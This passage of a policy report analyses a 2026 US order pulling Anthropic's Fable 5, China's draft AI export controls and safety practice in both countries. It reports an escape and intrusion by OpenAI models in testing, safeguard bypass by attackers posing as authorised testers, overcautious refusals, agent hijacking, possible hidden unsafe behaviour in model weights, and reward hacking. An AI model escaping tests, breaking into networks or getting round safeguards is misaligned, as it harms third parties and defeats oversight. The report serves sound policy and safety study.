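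Some suspected that the order was retaliation. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials also told reporters that the order was about cybersecurity, but Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence and did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. But two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that its concern about hacking was at least partly genuine.

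### Reactions in allied countries

European politicians had warned for years that Washington could switch off services Europe depended on. Nolan (2026) collected their reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can cut it off. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could end overnight. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Britain, Australia and Singapore.

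In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, treated AI capability as the central question for national defence. Although the order was meant as a safety measure, Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, responded to it by criticising Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) also raised concerns about the future of open models. It argued that talk of existential risk was serving to justify restricting access to the most advanced systems, which makes independent audits harder. Küsters's *US Access Ban on Anthropic's Fable/Mythos 5* described technological self-sufficiency as unrealistic and recommended credible alternatives, including competitive open-weight models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are currently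 Chinese.

Britain and the EU asked for exemptions. Chandler (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* that Washington was unlikely to grant Britain's request. European and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but as of June 22 the Americans had made no commitments.

The public money in this debate came from decisions made before the order. Britain had announced its £500 million Sovereign AI Unit in April and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware earlier in June. The European Commission had presented its Technological Sovereignty Package on June 3, nine days before the order. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years but does not settle who will pay. It also aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Under the proposal, only about 10% of cloud contracts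 would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

Other proposals did not yet have a budget. Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis called for a €100 billion European fund, and Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion. Meanwhile the French defence company Thales agreed to work with Google on a "sovereign cloud" for Germany, and the British AI developer Ineffable Intelligence chose Google's cloud for its own models. The order greatly strengthened the argument for existing plans, but none of these sums can be attributed to it. The order ended before a government could have planned a data centre.

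### Whether customers moved to other models

Five US senators warned in August that customers and allies might protect themselves by adopting Chinese models. As evidence, they cite the share price of a Chinese AI lab on the Entity List, which roughly doubled after June 12 (U.S. Senate, 2026). The increase is evidence of what investors expected, but it doesn't show that customers switched. The senators don't name the lab, but if it was Z.ai, investors may also have been reacting to GLM-5.2, which the company released in June.

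It is doubtful that many customers switched to Chinese models in those 18 days. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models kept working, and customers could go back to Opus 4.8 or try GPT-5.5. The order may have a larger effect on later decisions. Spencer Fane now recommends that companies require AI suppliers to show they can switch models, and a cautious buyer could easily include a Chinese model as a backup.

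Usage figures would be hard to interpret even if Anthropic and its competitors published them. The shutdown affected both Americans and foreigners, so a researcher could not compare a country that lost Fable 5 with one that kept it. New contracts signed after July 1 would be better evidence. If foreign companies started spreading their spending over more suppliers and similar American companies did not, fear of another order would be a likely reason.

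### Who could use a Mythos-class model

Anthropic restricted access to its strongest hacking model before the government did. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to a small group of companies and institutions through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for finding and fixing software flaws. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by early June.

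| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos models with fewer safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 8 | Testers only, including AISI | Glasswing partners, some of them foreign (Mythos Preview) |
| June 9 to 12 | General public | Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers for Mythos 5 |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions (Mythos 5) |
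| From July 1 | General public | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting (Mythos 5) |

The foreign Glasswing partners could presumably go on using Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said on June 12 that the order did not affect its other models. But they lost the newer version, Mythos 5, and unlike the American partners, they did not get it back at the end of June.

US officials did not automatically trust companies based in allied countries. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that they worried about partners with close links to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications provider. Anthropic already refused Chinese-owned companies, but the officials seem to have been concerned about looser links than ownership. They did not publish their criteria for American companies either. In Hiru News' *US allows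 Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*, a lawyer at a free-speech organisation complained that nobody knew how the government chose them.

The original order did not exempt foreign evaluators. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order still covered its British staff as foreign nationals. Anthropic also had to shut out its own foreign employees until June 26, including any who might have helped fix the jailbreak.

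OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a milder version of the same process. On June 26 OpenAI released it to a small group of partners approved by the US government, and promised wider access within weeks. The government had requested this limit rather than ordered it, and the request did not single out foreigners. OpenAI cooperated reluctantly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal", and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the company found the government's reviews unsustainable.

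How much being left out harms cyber defence depends on whose software needs protection. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities before the shutdown. When an American company finds a flaw in a widely used web browser and the maker fixes it, users in Finland are safer too. But nobody in the programme is likely to examine a Finnish hospital's own booking system. The AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from AI security specialists, adds that many of the developers who keep shared software safe are not US citizens. The partial relief of June 26 helped these developers only if they worked for an approved American organisation.

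Defenders can also lose a model's help when its safeguards block their requests. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's network. According to the five senators, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too many of its requests. This is a clearer case of a customer turning to a Chinese model than anything known to have followed the June order, and overcautious safeguards caused it. Anthropic's settlement with the government made its models' safeguards stricter.

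### The new classifier

A classifier is a smaller AI system that watches a conversation and stops the main model when a request or answer looks dangerous. Anthropic trained a new one for Fable 5 during the shutdown. The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the request to Opus 4.8 instead. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a jailbreak that nobody has found yet.

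Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak must get through this margin before it reaches anything dangerous. It had already made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though Anthropic does not say how many more.

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a million programming requests include 100 harmful ones. A classifier that catches 99 of these and wrongly stops 1% of the rest will block about 10,100 requests, about 10,000 of them harmless. These numbers are invented, but they show why tightening a classifier slightly can annoy many programmers.

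Whether this was a good trade depends on who was right about the jailbreak. If the government was right, the classifier fixed a dangerous vulnerability. If Anthropic was right, the classifier blocks something people can do with Haiku 4.5, and its main effect is false alarms.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic also began drafting a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Spencer Fane compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws. The June proposal has four criteria:

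- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what other available tools, including weaker models, can already do.
- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack the same technique makes possible.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone can find or obtain the technique.

Anthropic did not explain how to combine the four scores, and the method can greatly change the result. If each score runs from 0 to 3, Amazon's jailbreak might, on Anthropic's account, get 0 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 2 for ease and 3 for discoverability, since it amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. Adding the scores gives 6 out of 12, a moderately serious problem, while multiplying them gives 0. Multiplication seems to fit the proposal's purpose better, because a jailbreak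 that gives attackers nothing new is harmless however easy it is to use.

With the scale, the two sides in June would have known which facts they disagreed about, and they could have tested the same prompts on Kimi K2.7 before the shutdown instead of after it. The scale would not have settled the argument, because the government believed that the jailbreak opened up Mythos's full abilities and would have given it high scores for capability gain and breadth.

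The first criterion also ties American safety decisions to progress in China. When a new open-weight model catches up with an American one, a jailbreak of the American model gives attackers less of an advantage, so the jailbreak's score falls. The 2025 rule similarly exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. Comparing against open models is sensible when deciding whether to withdraw a product, but it could also become an excuse to relax safeguards each time a less careful developer publishes a powerful model.

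### Government testing and who benefited

Anthropic promised to give the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide engineers to help the testers. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, share its threat reports before publication and set aside computing power for joint research. Much of this extends existing work. Anthropic and the government had been testing models together for nearly two years, and the June 2 executive order had already created a way to test models before release.

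The order affected the new classifier most, at least in its timing. Anthropic trained it in under three weeks while its best product was offline, much as OpenAI hurried to meet the Garante's demands while Italians could not use ChatGPT. Anthropic would probably have blocked the technique eventually without the order, since it updates its classifiers as people find new jailbreaks. The severity scale also came from the dispute. Anthropic could have proposed one without a shutdown, but it and its competitors had not agreed on one before.

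Other countries shared in only some of these gains. The classifier protects people everywhere from misuse of Fable 5, though its false alarms also affect programmers in every country. Any developer or government could use the scale once it is finished, although the three partners that Anthropic named are all American. The promises about testing and early warnings were made only to the US government, so a British or French official who wants to know whether the next model is dangerous still depends on Anthropic's goodwill or on what the US government chooses to share.

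The order may also have discouraged companies from telling the government about problems. Amazon reported a weakness, and within days its business partner, Anthropic, lost its flagship product, so the next company to find a jailbreak may hesitate to report it. Anthropic had also reportedly tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval, but the order still came three days later. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can trigger enforcement.

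Kessler saw the threat as an advantage. He told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary scheme. The threat will probably make more companies submit their models for testing. But it may also make them less candid about what they find in their own tests, and government testers rely heavily on what companies tell them.

The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI should have to issue a written finding of danger before BIS can restrict a model, that Congress should see the finding within 48 hours, and that emergency orders should expire after 30 days unless the government produces new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have changed anything in June, because the order lasted only 18 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because officials would have had to set out the evidence that Anthropic says it received only verbally.

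### The comparison with encryption

Critics of the order often point to the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Federal investigators pursued the programmer Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption software. By 1996 the Clinton administration had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's controls. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that it did so because officials could not contain published mathematics. It predicts that controls on AI will fail in the same way, because a trained model is a file that anyone can send in seconds.

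This is true of Kimi K2.7 but not of Fable 5. Anthropic keeps Fable's weights on servers it controls and sends customers only answers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) draws the same distinction between software that people can copy and a service they use remotely. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide within hours, which Zimmermann could not have done with his program once people had copied it. A closed model is more like the advanced chips that the article regards as controllable, because both depend on a few physical sites.

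The comparison with encryption works better for alternatives to the controlled product. Foreigners could get the disputed ability from Kimi K2.7, as they could get encryption from published mathematics. The government also had trouble separating attack from defence, since both begin with a search for flaws. It had faced this problem before, after the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 41 countries, added controls on "intrusion software" in 2013. The definition was so broad that it covered the tools security researchers use to test networks. The Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule after researchers and the industry objected.

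Running a model on its own servers also doesn't guarantee that a company can control who uses it or how. In November 2025 Anthropic revealed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. Claude carried out 80–90% of the work. Anthropic did not serve China at the time, and the attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company doing authorised tests. They would have found a rule against foreign nationals no harder to evade unless Anthropic had checked every customer's identity. But Anthropic could close their accounts once it noticed them, whereas the developer of an encryption program has no way to cut off its users.

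The difference between the two cases will shrink if someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. scaling01 projects that a Chinese developer will match Mythos Preview around March 2027. If that model is open-weight, an American order could still block foreigners from using Anthropic's servers, but they could get the same capability elsewhere.

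## China's draft export controls and foreign reliance on its open models

If a Chinese developer matches Mythos Preview in 2027, foreigners will be able to download its model only if the developer publishes the weights. The Chinese government may soon have a say in whether it does. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine.

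### The registration duty and the draft

The only part of the announcement in force requires Chinese companies to register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies. It took effect on October 16 and applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The company must name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. Exports already under way on October 16 must also be registered.

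The bans and licences themselves are still in draft. The public could comment until November 15, and no final catalogue was known by early December. The registration duty lasts until the final version takes effect.

DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22 to release models openly and to license them for use abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the same account's assurance that AI companies can continue "with their commercialization efforts as usual". But registering under the announcement means providing information, not seeking permission, so the quick registrations are weak evidence of how the ministry will treat licence applications once the catalogue is final.

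### Which models the draft covers

The draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from a Chinese magazine, sets out the details for AI. The ban covers models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law, and high-performing agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government affairs. The core technology of any other large model is restricted if the model meets one of three tests:

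- Its training took at least 10^26 computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The first limit, on training computation, is the one the Biden administration used in its withdrawn rule of January 2025. Few Chinese models are likely to reach it before they reach the second, on total parameters. Most large Chinese models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the total can grow without a matching rise in computation. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters used for each token, times the number of tokens. For V3, that gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the first limit.

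TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion. The article wrongly attributes Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI, but Rong also places both Chinese models above 2 trillion. The draft would not restrict either model much, because it exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers.

| Model | Parameters | Weights published? | Position under the draft |
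|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | No | Restricted |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Yes | Over the size limit, but the published version is exempt |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | 3.5 trillion | Yes, an open version | Over the size limit, but the open version is exempt |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Yes | Under the size limit, and exempt in any case |

Rong counts V4 Pro among the world's ten best models, so it would meet the third test if DeepSeek had kept it closed. That ranking is doubtful, since CAISI put the model eight months behind the frontier in the spring, but it might be right if the list includes only the best model from each company. A company whose model is near tenth place could also need a licence one month and not the next.

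For a closed model such as ERNIE 5.0, the rules depend on where it runs. CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) carries the ministry's answers on this point. Suppose that a bank in Brazil wants to use ERNIE:

- Through Baidu's API, app or website, the bank needs nothing from Beijing, because the model stays where it is.
- If Baidu installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad, it needs a licence but can get one more or less automatically.
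- If Baidu installs it on the bank's servers, it needs an ordinary licence, which the ministry could refuse.

Lightweight versions that run on a phone or laptop are exempt.

China's draft follows the older American view that only the technology itself can be exported. The American order in June did nearly the opposite by treating a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export although the weights never left Anthropic's servers. The two countries have also switched positions on weights, with the United States dropping its export-control category for them in November, a month after China proposed one.

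Under the draft, new open releases would get the same near-automatic licence as a company's own foreign cloud. The draft would therefore not end large Chinese open models, a possibility Saillofest (2026) raised in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* on the day of the announcement. But developers, who can now publish weights whenever they like, would need a licence for restricted models, and the ministry could make that licence harder to get without a new law.

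### Why Beijing wants the controls

The ministry gives safety as its first reason. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports the ministry's concern that attackers could use AI to write and disguise malicious code, then use it against infrastructure and other sensitive systems. The ministry also calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country.

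The draft's proposed export ban on technology for generating malicious code fits this explanation well, as does its proposed licence requirement for AI tools that find software flaws. Its lenient treatment of open releases fits much less well, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that within a week of the draft, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the model for which Anthropic says the company had tried to collect hacking skills from Claude.

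The effect on open models depends largely on how the ministry interprets the ban on malicious-code technology. Almost any strong programming model can write malware once its safeguards are removed, so a broad interpretation would stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models. A narrow interpretation would cover only specialised attack tools. The ministry has promised easy licences for open releases, which suggests the narrow interpretation.

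Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) talk more about keeping core technology in the country. That aim fits the draft better, because a test based on the world's top ten measures how advanced a model is, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. The ministry also says it will remove technologies from the list when they are no longer advanced. This makes sense if the aim is to protect a lead, but less so if the aim is to prevent harm, since an old tool for attacking power stations may still work.

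Beijing wants to prevent cases like that of Manus, a Chinese start-up that made a popular AI agent. As Rong recounts, Manus moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026, and Manus became independent again in August. The authorities had to act after the sale was public, whereas the registration duty requires a company with listed technology to report such a change of control beforehand.

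Others see the draft as a move in the trade dispute with Washington. It came a few weeks after President Xi Jinping visited the United States, when the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), the trade expert Wendy Cutler takes the draft as a sign that the trade truce is fragile and warns that the United States may retaliate. A draft is useful in a negotiation because Beijing can soften it before it becomes final.

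Bargaining can't be the whole explanation, because the plan predates the visit. According to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), the Financial Times reported on July 21 that the commerce ministry was asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu how to limit transfers of advanced technology abroad. Relations were already bad by then, with Washington threatening sanctions over Moonshot's newly released Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the same ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. The draft probably serves more than one purpose, but most of its detailed rules concern the transfer of technology and companies, and very few would give Beijing quick leverage over American users.

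### Who has built on Chinese models

China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that the controls could affect foreign companies' access to key technologies. In AI, the most exposed companies are those that build on Chinese open-weight models. Nobody can count them exactly, because one download may end up on thousands of machines or none, and a company that runs a model on its own servers has no reason to tell the developer. Microsoft's figures for DeepSeek's market share measure visits to AI services, so they don't count businesses that have built Qwen into their own software.

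On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that names the best-known American users of Chinese models: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a popular programming tool. According to the chairs, both start-ups and large companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work. These examples show that well-known companies are willing to use the models, but not how much of each company's work depends on them.

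Price alone could explain much of the foreign reliance on China's open models. According to AISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro costs about 1/45 as much per task as Claude Opus 4.5 on work that both can do. A company with many simple requests would need a strong reason to use the more expensive model.

Chinese open models matter more outside the United States because there are fewer alternatives. Yandex and T-Bank built Russian models on Qwen, and European developers shut out of Meta's newer Llama models had few non-Chinese options besides Mistral's. After the June order against Fable 5, some Europeans began to see open weights as protection against a sudden decision in Washington.

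### What a user keeps if the releases stop

DeepSeek published V4 Pro under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work. Neither a developer nor its government can recall weights that others have already downloaded. The exemption in the Chinese draft reflects this, since requiring an export licence for a file already on thousands of foreign computers would achieve nothing.

Beijing could refuse an export licence for the next version, or the developer could keep it closed, as Baidu did with ERNIE 5.0. A foreign company would then still have a model that works as well as before, but its competitors would move on to better ones.

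Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of how far behind a company relying on Chinese open models could fall. Kimi K3 has a preliminary score of 155.5, which put it about six months behind the American trend at its release in July 2026. If no better open model appeared and the frontier kept its pace, a company that stayed with K3 would be about 18 months behind by July 2027. Switching to an American open model would not help much at first. OpenAI's August 2025 open model scores 141, 14.5 points below K3, a gap equal to roughly a year of progress at the frontier. A newer American release might be considerably better.

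Eighteen months may hardly matter to a company that sorts customer emails, but it would hurt the maker of a programming tool, whose customers compare the tool every week with products built on the latest closed models. Ageing also makes a model less secure, because no developer will repair weaknesses that researchers find later. Users can make some repairs themselves, since open weights allow further training, but that takes skilled people.

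| What a foreign company uses | What Washington could do | What Beijing could do |
|---|---|---|
| An American model through an API | Cut off access within hours, as in June | Nothing, outside China |
| A Chinese model through an API | Forbid companies under its control to use it | Order the provider to stop, though the draft exempts this route |
| Chinese weights it has already downloaded | Forbid companies under its control to use them | Nothing |
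| The next Chinese weights | Forbid companies under its control to use them | Refuse the export licence |

A company in Lyon that replaced Claude with Kimi K3 after the June order, and runs it on its own machines, therefore no longer risks losing its model in an afternoon. It risks falling behind over a year or two instead, which leaves time to find a replacement. It still relies on a foreign developer for every improvement. If it uses Kimi through Moonshot's API, it gains much less, since Moonshot can close the account and sees the company's data.

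Countries that depend on Chinese weights face the same risk on a larger scale. A Russian bank can keep using its current model whatever Beijing decides, but without new Chinese weights it would itself have to pay for the most expensive part of training, using chips that Russia has trouble buying. China's commerce ministry has promised to ease exports for technology sharing and building AI capacity to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated. Such preferential access is valuable only if other countries can't get the same technology. Beijing can't restrict an open-weight model to favoured countries, so if it came to value this kind of influence, it would have a reason to keep the best models closed.

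China has an equally good reason to keep its models open. Foreign developers who build on Qwen write tools for it, find its faults and make it a standard. If China banned new releases, they would switch to American or European models within a few product cycles.

### American proposals to bar the models

The two House chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative. They call the spread of Chinese models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years.

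Their security concern remains even when a company runs a model on its own computers. Running it locally stops prompts from going to China, as it did for Italians who downloaded R1 after losing DeepSeek's app. But a developer could in principle train a model to write subtly unsafe code in certain situations, and a buyer who inspects the weights can't reliably find such behaviour. How likely this is remains guesswork. Even a small chance may justify a ban for a power grid, but it is harder to see what an attacker would gain from a holiday-rental website.

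The warning about removal is true of some users and exaggerated for others. A company that sends ordinary requests to a Chinese model can often switch as easily as many Chinese developers did when OpenAI cut them off in 2024. A company that has further trained a Chinese model on its own data can reuse the data, but has to repeat the training on a new model and test the result. Removal could well take years in a hospital network or a power station, where operators have to approve every software change.

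A ban would also need to define a Chinese model. Suppose an American company takes Qwen, trains it for months on its own programming data and sells the result under a new name. The weights have changed and no data goes to China, but any hidden behaviour from the original may have survived. If the ban covers such models, federal contractors will have to trace the origin of every model in the software they buy, even when their suppliers don't know it. If it doesn't, companies could get around the ban with a few weeks of extra training.

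The proposed ban would leave Airbnb and DoorDash free to use Chinese models outside federal work and sensitive infrastructure. It might still lead them to switch, because a company that hopes for government customers may prefer to use one model for all its products. If a good American open model is available at a similar price, such a company would lose little by switching. Otherwise, it would have to pay for a closed American model, while a foreign competitor would keep using the Chinese one.

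## Safety practice in American and Chinese companies

One argument for barring Chinese models from American infrastructure is that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Since 2024, while governments and companies have been cutting off access to models, safety promises in the two countries have become more alike, but developers' safety practices before a release have converged much less.

### What each side has promised

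At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework that set limits on severe risks, and to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep within those limits. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, though others signed later. The frameworks were due in February 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found later that year that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise, and that compliance was uneven among the other companies.

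China's AI Industry Alliance, a trade body with close links to the state, drew up its own safety commitments in December 2024. Seventeen companies endorsed them, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models for weaknesses before release, protect data and be open about what their models can do. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, saw "a surprising consensus" between developers in the two countries. But the Chinese list has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. DeepSeek did not take part when companies renewed the commitments in July 2025. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that thirteen Chinese companies have also signed commitments on AI agents.

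Chinese official guidance has gone further on frontier risks than Chinese companies have. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's main AI standards committee published in September 2025, covers loss of human control, AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction and the spread of dangerous abilities through open models. The committee issued version 3.0 a year later, shortly before President Xi went to Washington. Both versions of the framework are advisory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. China's first national standards on AI security, which carry more weight than the framework, dealt with current harms and left out most frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #21*.

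The nearest Chinese equivalent to an American company's framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, which wrote it with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses the red line should not be released until its developer has reduced the risk. The framework resembles the Seoul approach but does not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. The laboratory may still influence them through its director, Zhou Bowen, who chairs a Chinese standards group on AI safety.

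"Safety" also has a political meaning in China. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that parts of the official view of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The effect is visible in the models. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A Chinese company can therefore spend heavily on "safety" without making its model any harder to use for a cyberattack.

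Chinese concern about catastrophic risk appears genuine. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements from Chinese experts and officials, including a warning that AI could eventually cause human extinction. MIRI, an American institute that wants far stricter limits on AI, has a reason to look for such statements. Chinese researchers are also publishing more on frontier safety, although publishing a paper costs less than delaying a product. Monthly output of these papers rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures cited by Jewish World Review.

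### What companies do before a release

Five companies, all part of American groups, published or updated fuller safety frameworks in the period covered by the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The index praises Anthropic's tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers, but finds that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical limits, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. It also recommends that Anthropic reverse part of version 3.0 of its framework, so American practice has not improved steadily from year to year.

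The companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. Law and market access probably explain part of the difference between American and Chinese practice, since Chinese developers who give away their model weights have little European revenue to protect, and none of the large ones signed the EU's code of practice.

Chinese developers must undergo a security assessment before a public release, while the American government's testing is voluntary. But the Chinese assessment mainly concerns what a chatbot says, including about politics. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Asia Society's account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, finds that Chinese developers treat safety largely as compliance. A company that treats safety this way will do little about dangers the rules don't mention.

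Several Chinese developers took further safety steps in 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and did not make the weights public until October. Concordia AI also reported that Moonshot had limited Kimi's help with offensive hacking and that ByteDance had created a safety department. It said DeepSeek was working on "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly.

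Of Z.ai's precautions, its staged release is the most like American practice, since Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first. The practices differ once Z.ai releases the weights, because anyone can then remove its precautions. None of these steps is the framework with risk limits that the company, as Zhipu, promised in Seoul.

### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

The most detailed comparison of safeguards is CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It tested the models for two kinds of failure that people often confuse.

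A jailbreak is a user's attempt to bypass a model's safeguards. CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to send openly malicious requests to DeepSeek and American models. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model in the evaluation, complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Agent hijacking is an attack on the user of an AI agent. An agent that reads emails or websites may follow instructions an attacker has planted there instead of the user's. CAISI tested such attacks in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models.

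The harm implied by a ratio of 12 depends on how often the American agent follows planted instructions. If an American office agent follows three of the 100 planted instructions it meets in a year, one built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 would follow about 36. If the American agent follows one in a thousand, the DeepSeek agent would follow about one in 83, and many small companies would accept that risk for a much cheaper model.

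These results are strong evidence about models from 2025, but CAISI's later reports don't update them. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking covers capability and censorship, and its report on V4 Pro covers capability and cost. Neither includes a test of jailbreaks or hijacking. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 measured how well the model could hack. The American government has carefully tracked how capable Chinese models are, but its published results don't show whether their safeguards have improved.

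Chinese evaluators have helped to fill this gap, and they have less reason than American ones to exaggerate Chinese faults. When Shanghai AI Laboratory tested leading Chinese and American models against its own limits in 2025, none crossed a red line, but most crossed the lower yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines for biology and chemistry. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a separate evaluation by a state-affiliated body found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse, which agrees with CAISI's finding.

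*ChinAI #351* reports that the state institute CAICT invited companies to register for its first safety assessments of 2026. Careless companies probably won't volunteer, so good results would be weak evidence about safety practice at companies that weren't tested.

Concordia AI has the most recent trend data. Its monitoring platform covers both American and Chinese models, so the trends don't describe Chinese practice alone. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while protection against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The two reports are compatible, because a model can refuse more harmful requests than its predecessor and still be more dangerous when it fails to refuse.

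### How the comparison model changes the result

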